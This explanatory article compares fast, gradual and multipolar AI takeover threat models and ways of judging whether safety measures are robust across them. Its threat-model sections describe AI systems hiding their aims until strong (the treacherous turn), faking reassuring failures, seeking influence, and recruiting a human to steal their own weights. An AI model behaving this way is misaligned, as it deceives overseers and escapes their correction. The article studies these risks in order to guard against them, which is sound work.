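# AI safety measures that hold up under different takeover scenarios

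## Fast, gradual and multipolar loss of control

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems come to shape the future and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. In a fast takeover, one AI system, or a group of them acting together, gains decisive power within days to months. In a gradual takeover, people lose control over years as AI takes over work, decisions and institutions, and no single event marks the loss. In a multipolar scenario, many developers, states or AI systems hold comparable power, and the harm comes from their competition or conflict. Each is a threat model, an account of who or what causes the catastrophe, how fast, and by what route.

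Governments and companies have to commit themselves before anyone knows which threat model is right, because laws and treaties take years to prepare, and money or political attention given to one danger is not available for another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at a developer, Google DeepMind, as an "evidence dilemma". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work.) Work on preventing severe harm has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it, because the harm would be too severe to wait for it to happen and respond afterwards.

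### How developers make and run AI models

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it with a program that feeds it enormous amounts of data, scores its output, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the score. Reading the weights does not directly reveal what the model will do. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

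Running a trained model, called inference, takes a tiny fraction of the computing per task that training took, so a company that has trained one model can run a great many copies of it. The company uses some of these copies itself, often before or without releasing the model publicly. This is called internal deployment, and it matters here because the most capable AI in existence may be writing code and running experiments to develop its successor while the public knows little about it.

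By late 2026, the strongest models work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, alone or in teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, and their capabilities are still rising fast. People still run these companies, as well as governments and armies. All three threat models start from roughly this position.

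### Fast takeover

The case for a fast takeover begins with a feedback loop called the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than people can. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a loop in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research.

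Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that the loop of AI self-improvement could run extremely fast, and that the slow pace of research beforehand does not indicate how fast. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The physicists had stacked layers of uranium and graphite without much happening. The reaction would have died away if each neutron had produced an average of 0.9994 new ones, but at the fifty-seventh layer the average reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes.

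The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a rapid rise in capability could lead to a takeover. The leading system pulls so far ahead that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. Its aims differ from those its developers intended, but they do not find out in time because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn: the system cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Until then, smarter systems have fewer accidents and do better on tests in a sealed environment, so years of experience will have taught everyone to expect more capable systems to be safer.

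A treacherous turn does not require planning far in advance. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers until it is intelligent enough to realize that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal more effectively. A system might even accept its own shutdown, failing in a way that reassures engineers so that they place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

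In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that a project need not out-produce the whole economy to become dominant, since overpowering the world's armies might be enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a billion-dollar team that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would more likely seize a rich firm's assets than lose to it. Christiano thought the outcome depended on whether capability could jump quickly and unexpectedly; without such a jump, the case for one dominant system is weak.

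*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) focuses on a different step toward takeover, acquiring new knowledge. A superintelligent system trying to overpower humanity with new biotechnology, for example, would have to learn things nobody knows yet, and the experiments would take time however intelligent it was. Luuk models intelligence as the probability β that an agent picks the best available hypothesis to test instead of picking at random. If a fraction *r* of the candidates is productive, each pick succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. Each pick by an agent with β = 0.9 is therefore at most nine times as likely to succeed as one by an agent with β = 0.1, however rare productive hypotheses are. In the simulations, an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in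 a physical one.

That gap follows mostly from Luuk's assumptions that each physical test is a hundred times slower and that intelligence can't shorten a test. The argument is more useful for identifying where fast takeover is plausible. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck loosens where the decisive moves are purely digital. It also disappears where a dangerous capability already exists and the system only has to get past a narrow permission to use it.

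The best-known recent version of the story is *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI agents like today's lead to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027.

### Gradual takeover

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* opens by rejecting the idea of a malicious system that surprises its makers. Its first half describes a gradual failure, going out "with a whimper". Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but badly for the underlying goals, such as reducing actual crime. Machine learning widens that gap. Automated companies eventually maximize profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and automated police forces eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures, until the system becomes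 too complex for human reasoning to fix. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need them. Firms have to hire people and please them as customers. In the US, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

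In their account, this dependence weakens as AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in one role after another. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Wages shrink as a share of income, which reduces the taxes and purchasing power that gave ordinary people leverage. Institutions keep working but no longer need to serve people to survive. At the extreme, people cannot afford land, energy or food in an economy that looks rich by the usual statistics. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or betraying anyone.

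Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people see a gradual loss of control coming, using one institution to rein in another shifts the burden. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing the policies meant to restrain them. Christiano, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), gave another reason the process would be hard to reverse. Once society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, it has no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement.

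Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds Kulveit and colleagues' account sociologically thin because it describes feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that counteracts it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people who feel threatened by a technology organise, and others organise against them. The criticism is fair about how smooth the slide is, but it weakens the economic argument less, because Kulveit and colleagues accept that some will resist and argue that they will lose to competitors who do not. Whether that holds depends on how much of the world can resist at once.

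### Multipolar failure

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* focuses on the process that connects AI systems rather than on the systems themselves. A robust agent-agnostic process reaches the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front.

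In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that automates management. Companies that automate more can close deals faster, so the others have to follow. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing firms begin to trade mostly with one another, until together they need no outside input. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court any harm. Countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, water and eventually oxygen. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. Both retellings end the same way because companies still face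 competitive pressure to produce.

The production web depends more on misalignment than it appears to. Critch's firms go wrong partly because their real objectives are opaque products of training that nobody chose. A firm whose AI faithfully served its owners could join the same web, produce just as efficiently, and still spend the proceeds as the owners wished. The essay's "flash war" is a clearer example of a catastrophe with a structural cause. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Neither system has aims of its own. The mutual threat turns an error into a catastrophe, whether the order to retaliate comes from a machine or from officers whom the machine has misinformed.

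### Five features that separate the threat models

| | Fast takeover | Gradual takeover | Multipolar scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Days to months, perhaps with no visible sign | Years, with no agreed moment of alarm | Years in a production web, minutes in a flash war |
| Number of actors | One system or one group | Very many, without a common plan | Several or many of comparable power |
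| Do humans run the key institutions? | Yes, until the takeover | In name, and less and less in fact | At first; competition rewards those who hand over |
| Do AI systems conceal their aims? | Yes, in the standard account | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| One event or many? | One | Many small losses | One war, or many steps of competition |

A response can wait until the danger is visible only if there is enough warning time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress in general would force the world to make decisions much faster than its institutions can handle, with no room for slow trial and error. Even smooth progress could leave little time. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they add that automated research could make those inputs grow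 so quickly that smooth progress takes very few months. A gradual takeover would leave plenty of time to respond, but agreement would be hard to reach.

The more actors are involved, the more of them have to change course. A fast takeover might depend on the conduct of a single company, but in Critch's stories, when one company is restrained, another takes its place. Control of institutions matters because someone has to carry out a decision. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order that is ignored, and whose emergency response then relies on the same automated systems.

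How much good behaviour tells us about a system's safety depends on whether the system hides its aims. If it does, as in the treacherous turn, a clean record is weak evidence because safe and dangerous systems would both produce one. If it does not, records and tests can be taken more or less at face value, but they may measure the wrong thing, since every system in a gradual takeover could be doing exactly what its user asked. The pace of harm also matters, because people cannot learn from a single catastrophe in time to prevent it, whereas a series of smaller harms at least gives them the chance to learn from the early ones.

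### How the threat models run into one another

The three models can overlap, because speed and the number of powers vary separately. Critch tabulates combinations of the two, including slow and fast versions of multipolar failure. In one fast version, automated trading organisations are doing business with almost every major company 150 days after the software's release. Gradual takeover usually involves many actors too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, with small disruptions weakening society until it collapses after a critical event.

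A gradual takeover can also end abruptly. The second half of Christiano's essay describes going out "with a bang". Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since performing well is a good way to gain it. These systems make themselves useful for years. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack leaves society unable to recover if many automated systems fail together, and the systems' incentives change. Christiano adds that if people are good at correcting small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them. If progress is very fast, the same problems arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the economy, which brings the story close to Bostrom's. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could also cause a sudden break, by setting off a social conflict before the technology arrives.

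Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, can occur in any of the three scenarios. A small group could use a powerful system to seize a government. A state whose police and army run on AI could crush protest before it forms, which is a step in the gradual scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. Rival states could turn AI weapons on each other. Misuse and misalignment can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recruits a human criminal to help it steal its own weights.

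## How a claim of robustness is argued and tested

People call an AI safety measure robust when they believe it is worth taking whether loss of control comes suddenly, gradually or through competition among many powers. The claim depends on which scenarios they considered and what they count as a good result in each. Two people can agree about what a measure would do in every scenario and still disagree about whether to take it if they use different criteria for choosing under uncertainty.

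### Four criteria and an example in which they disagree

The most familiar criterion is to choose the measure with the highest expected value, which is its average effect across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. This criterion is awkward to use when nobody can defend any particular set of probabilities.

Three other criteria don't use probabilities. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the measure whose worst result is best. Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage, defines a measure's regret in a scenario as the gap between its effect and that of the best measure available in that scenario, and selects the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Robust satisficing sets a threshold for a good enough result and accepts any measure that meets it in every scenario.

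The numbers below are invented. They show how many percentage points each of three imaginary measures would take off the risk of catastrophe. A minus sign means the measure increases the risk.

| Measure | Fast | Gradual | Multipolar | Average with equal weights | Worst result | Largest regret | Average with weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
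| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2.25 |

If the three scenarios are equally likely, all three measures have an expected value of 2. Maximin selects B, the only measure that helps in every scenario. Minimax regret selects A, which is never more than 3 points worse than the best measure. Its largest shortfall is against C in the gradual scenario, whereas B falls 4 points short in a fast takeover and C falls 4 points short in the multipolar scenario. If the gradual scenario is twice as likely as either of the others, C has the highest expected value, even though it makes a multipolar catastrophe more likely. Under robust satisficing, the result depends on the threshold. Only B passes at 1 point, both A and B pass at zero, and no measure passes at 3. An advocate who picks the criterion after seeing these results can present any of the three measures as the right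 choice.

Two of these criteria also have well-known oddities. Maximin ignores likelihood, so a single far-fetched scenario can determine the choice. With minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones. If a fourth measure has effects of 0, 7 and 0, A's largest regret rises to 7 and B's to 5, while C's stays at 4. The choice then moves from A to C, even though the new measure is not chosen.

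Robust satisficing comes closest to what people usually mean by a robust measure. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) sets out two challenges to it, one of which is that it may get its appeal from probabilities it is meant to avoid. The paper points to an early definition from operations research, which measures robustness as the share of acceptable outcomes that a decision leaves open. Using that share is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally likely. Counting the scenarios in which a measure works makes the same assumption about scenarios. If an analyst splits the gradual scenario in the table into two versions, one led by companies and one by governments, and weights all four scenarios equally, gradual takeover gets half the total weight and C wins.

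The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough when a better option might be available. Mogensen and Thorstad note that robustness doesn't logically require settling. For example, the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of all possible probability assignments. In the invented example, B is best under about 38% of them, C under 32% and A under 31%. B wins, but only if every assignment counts equally, which is again an assumption about probability.

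### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. It comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, where analysts in the early 1980s were arguing about the worth of computer combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged their model-building colleagues to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

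Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that a model can show what follows from different assumptions even when no one knows which assumptions are true. Their main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan called for more groundwater and recycled water to meet growing demand but did not account for climate change.

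Decision-makers first settle on their goals, their options and the uncertainties that matter. Analysts then generate many plausible futures and test the plan in each one. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above its original estimate. Analysts tested its plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, economic conditions and the agency's success in carrying out the plan. It failed in 120 of them.

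The next step is a statistical search for what the failures have in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rainwater seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The agency could then revise the plan to address that weakness and test it again. Failures fell to about 30 in a version of the plan that kept the same early investments but added a check of supply and demand every five years, with corrections ready if the gap grew too large. Adding early improvements to recycling and dry-year storage cut them to 25. The agency stopped there, although a more difficult package of measures would have removed almost all the remaining failures.

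Lempert and colleagues ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another, rather than estimating the future first and then recommending the best plan for it. In the invented example, A has a higher expected value than B exactly when the probability of a fast takeover is above one third. People who can't agree on that probability may still agree on whether it is above one third.

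This approach can also expose an unnoticed assumption that decides the answer. In 2007 the US Congress debated and then renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. During the debate, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much compensation a future Congress would pay to owners without insurance. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, but at almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved money.

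Applying the full method to AI takeover is much harder. The water analysts had a model of how rain becomes supply. An early climate study by Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad recount, tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures. Although the analysts kept only futures consistent with fifty years of economic data, projected mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten. Analysts of AI takeover have no comparable record to check a model against.

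Adaptive plans also need warning signs that come early enough to act on. A water agency can review its supplies every five years, but a fast takeover might be over in weeks, and companies and states have reasons to keep the warning signs secret.

### Scenario planning and the choice of a grand strategy

Most work on AI therefore uses a few written scenarios instead of thousands of simulated ones. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning because forecasts about AI have a poor record. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, predictions only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, experts and people with outstanding forecasting records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, but their estimates did not converge.

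A scenario here is a combination of settings for a few uncertain features, such as when very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to control. According to Convergence Analysis, Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had 486 combinations, too many to think through one at a time, so they examined each feature separately. This can miss how features interact. For instance, more time before powerful AI arrives is valuable if controlling it is hard, but may not be if controlling it is easy. Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million combinations and used experts' forecasts to reduce them to four. That makes the analysis manageable, but it relies on forecasts, while the method is meant for situations where reliable forecasts aren't available.

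RAND also tests how people respond inside a scenario. Girven describes 52 runs of two-hour exercises in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry worked through one of nine crises involving AGI. Such exercises can show which decisions officials would have to make and which powers they would need, but not which crisis is likely.

Convergence Analysis later compared three grand strategies for AI governance. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI and help trustworthy developers build defensive technologies before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and races to build safe, powerful AI first. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop AI development above some level of capability.

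The comparison varies how long it takes until AI can fully replace a remote worker and how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build powerful systems that pursue their developers' intended aims. With more than twenty years to prepare, cooperative development is best at every level of difficulty. With less than five years and fairly easy alignment, strategic advantage becomes a stronger option, because there is little time for cooperation and a greater danger that hostile groups get the technology. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium is best unless there is a long time to prepare, because nobody could control the AI, whoever built it first. A moratorium also becomes attractive when alignment is moderately hard or easy if powerful AI is extremely close.

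This map reflects its creators' judgement rather than a model's output. They assumed that all three strategies were feasible and that the reader began with no preference among them. They also treated the speed of AI progress as closely tied to the time left before AI arrives, although AI could arrive late and still advance abruptly. Even so, the map gives good reason to doubt that any grand strategy is robust, because the preferred strategy changes across assumptions that informed people hold today.

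*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a way around this choice. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, and try to keep as many long-term options as possible, without trying to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

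Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, but they emphasise the dangers of rivalry between states. Their strategy could make a flash war less likely, but it would do less about companies and governments that no longer need people. Because it doesn't try to change the pace of AI, it also leaves in place the feedback loop that could lead to a fast takeover.

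Individual measures may be more robust than whole strategies. The grand strategies differ most about who should build powerful AI and how fast, and a measure can often be adopted without settling either question. Reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, would help regulators under cooperative development and a national project under strategic advantage, and would help persuade governments to agree to a moratorium. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) takes a similar approach. It sets out six typical national strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation.

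A measure can help one strategy and hurt another. Chip export controls may protect a national lead but make an international agreement harder to reach. A partial slowdown could be worse than none if it mainly holds back the most cautious developers. Splitting a strategy into parts makes the parts easier to test, but each part still has to pass its own test.

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that many robust measures were known. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals, the things worth achieving now to make later success more likely. He found that experienced people agreed very little on which goals would do more good than harm in the long run. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk. He made exceptions for a few goals, including particular lines of alignment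 research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that advanced AI is safe and secure.

One reader replied that almost nobody in the field had tried standard planning methods such as listing plausible goals and testing them against different futures. Researchers have done more of that work since, and they now know far more about what AI systems can do. Muehlhauser's doubt is still relevant because he questioned whether a goal helps or harms overall, and showing that a measure works as designed doesn't answer that.

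### Five arguments for robustness

People who call a measure robust usually rely on a shorter argument than a simulation or a full set of scenarios. Often they identify a bottleneck that every route to catastrophe must pass through. All three threat models involve very capable AI, for instance, and building it takes large amounts of computing power. But controlling a bottleneck may help much more in one scenario than in another. Limits on training could prevent a fast takeover by a future system while doing little about a gradual one caused by running existing systems in millions of workplaces. A takeover may also bypass the bottleneck, as it would Luuk's if it needed no slow physical experiments. Controlling a bottleneck also gives a state or company power that it could misuse.

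Supporters of testing and transparency often argue that the less we know about which scenario is coming, the more it is worth finding out. In the invented example, if the scenarios are equally likely, someone who has to choose blindly can expect a reduction of 2 percentage points. Someone who learns the scenario first can choose A, C or B accordingly and expect (6 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 3.7 points. The value of the information is the difference, about 1.7 points.

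Information has no value if it comes after the decision or if nobody can act on it. It can do harm if it is wrong, such as a good test result from a system that is hiding its aims. Information about what AI can do may also encourage rivals to race. An argument from the value of information therefore needs to identify a decision that the information would change and someone able to change it in time.

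Much recent strategic advice is based on option value, the value of being able to choose later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action". It starts from the view that nobody yet knows the best course for the United States, and recommends spending money now to preserve options. The money would go towards understanding frontier AI at home and abroad, technology to verify compliance with possible agreements, emergency plans and much else.

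Convergence Analysis gave a similar reason for making cooperative development the default. A government can move from it to a national race or a moratorium, but a race is difficult to stop once it has begun. But an option is valuable only if someone can and will use it before it expires, and its value also depends on how much people will learn by waiting. Some options also exclude others. A country that builds the capacity to race may lose the trust it would need to negotiate a pause.

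The simplest argument seems to be that if a measure costs almost nothing, even a small chance that it helps could justify it. But an inexpensive measure can still take up scarce political attention, and a weak rule can make people feel safe enough to oppose a stronger one. Measure C in the invented example could be free and still be a bad choice for anyone who expects a multipolar scenario. Showing that a measure causes no harm is not enough either, because a measure that does nothing in any scenario would pass that test. A "no-regret" claim means little unless its supporters give evidence of a benefit and have looked for a scenario in which the measure makes matters worse.

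People also argue that a measure is robust if it appeals both to those who expect a fast takeover and to those who don't, since it then seems to depend less on either forecast. But the two groups may have different versions of the measure in mind or share a mistaken assumption.

All five arguments are more convincing when their supporters name the scenarios they considered. Analysts at RAND argued in July 2026 that the ability to manage AI risk and recover from incidents would contribute to success in all five of the AI races they distinguish. Their argument is evidence that this ability is robust across different kinds of competition, but it doesn't show what the ability would achieve if a single company lost control of its most capable system before any rival had a comparable one.

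### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, proposes a more concrete test. Anyone with a policy proposal should write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government, company or other participant is acting on its incentives. If the story works only because a government ignores an obvious chance to cheat on a treaty, the proposal rests on an optimistic assumption.

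Writing out the steps can expose other weaknesses. A call for "democratic" AI development may turn out to express only approval of democracy. Retraining displaced workers helped during earlier waves of automation, but it may not help if AI can soon do the new jobs too. People who want their country to win the race to AGI have to explain what it would do with its lead.

While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the AI Futures Project realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The writers added an earlier crash programme to build it, and the exercise changed what they thought governments should prioritise now. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published that July, presents the resulting scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence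 from 2030 to 2040.

The clearest example in the 2025 proposal is legal liability, which makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading American company uses an AI system internally to make its research fifty times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it loses its lead if it shuts the system down. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma, because a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a catastrophe that would also destroy the courts.

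The AI Futures Project accepts that someone mainly worried about misuse could reasonably disagree, because courts would still exist after most attacks and could make developers pay. A policy may also be worth having if it solves only part of the problem. For such a policy, the writers suggest imagining a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort their usual expectations to construct it.

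They regard anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk of the method. People tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail, and even a forecaster's best guess about the future may be improbable. A policy designed around one story could fail in most others. The proposed remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points. One commenter objected to the method's question about incentives, arguing that political leaders often act on pride or impulse against their country's interests.

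A story in which a proposal succeeds shows that it can work in at least one future, whereas a claim of robustness covers every scenario under consideration. Legal liability does badly on that test, starting with a fast takeover, where it comes too late. In Critch's production web, nobody can show a court any harm until it is too late. In the gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a worker who loses bargaining power to AI may have no one to sue, because every company involved could be obeying the law.

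## What people with opposed forecasts agree should be done

Few advocates write out a scenario for every threat model. An easier way to look for robust measures is to ask people who already expect different futures what they would all support. Their agreement is better evidence if their forecasts really conflict and if the statement they sign is specific enough to rule out some policies.

### The joint essay of November 2025

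Two widely read and opposed forecasts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to misaligned superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it.

That July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint text from conversations with both sides. He rewrote it with Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan and two other *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland,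 until everyone agreed it represented their views. The magazine *Asterisk* published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The first five of its eleven points are forecasts centered on "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best people at virtually everything people can do, but is faster and cheaper. Nobody in the group thought it would probably arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

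The other six points concern policy. Both sides would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to build enough expertise to follow the technology and to coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves. They think current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

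Both sides also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about what happens if alignment stays unsolved. Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls will still help manage AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If controls hold, a company can restrict what a possibly misaligned system is able to do and carry on, but if they fail, it should not build the system until it has solved alignment.

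The rule against AI control of critical systems also has a limit, stated in a footnote. *AI 2027* holds that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI later, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI, and deciding how to use it, to remain human work. The two sides therefore agree on the rule for now, but not on whether it should ever be lifted.

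Most of this agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the policies are for a period in which both sides expect much the same thing. Their agreement on how to handle a secret intelligence explosion is stronger evidence, because their forecasts conflict there. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to prevent that. Yet both sides want companies to publish news of capabilities, safety methods and incidents quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan had already written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself, so monitoring could produce evidence that would change their forecast.

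### Where the two sides stood in late 2026

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts responses by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. People who want to shield existing institutions from AI take only the obstacles seriously. Few people take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position.

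They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they treat alignment as one defence among many and want society's resilience to become central. They also take AI-driven AI research seriously enough to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier AI agents produced.

Three weeks after that essay, Lifland (2026) set out a very different priority in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and the AI Futures Project think the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They believe making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.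 Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making it the main way to keep society safe.

Both sides want to know what is happening at the frontier of AI, though they agree much less about what to do with that information. Kapoor and colleagues are building tests to help find out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues would make all AI research public.

### Surveys of experts

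A survey can reach more people than a negotiated essay, but the choice of whom to invite limits how much disagreement it can find. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AGI companies, universities and civil society on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and 51 replied. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance and for their availability, so someone who considered AGI a distraction was unlikely to be invited.

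Participants rated 50 practices for AGI companies on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average across the practices, 85.2% of participants agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% support, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment before deployment, outside audits and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model had the lowest average rating. A rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing ones had the second lowest and drew the most opposition, at 16.2%. Registering large training runs with a government ranked 43rd, and treating internal deployment much like public release ranked 45th.

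Even these low-ranked practices had positive average scores. But several are the practices that would matter most in a fast takeover, which could begin with a jump in capability inside one company. The most popular practices are easier to accept partly because they are less specific. Few people would object to "appropriate safety restrictions", and each person can decide what is appropriate.

Respondents from AGI companies supported the practices more strongly than academics did, with an average score of 1.54 against 1.16. This makes the support harder to dismiss as coming from people who wouldn't have to follow them, although companies would decide for themselves how to carry out many of the practices.

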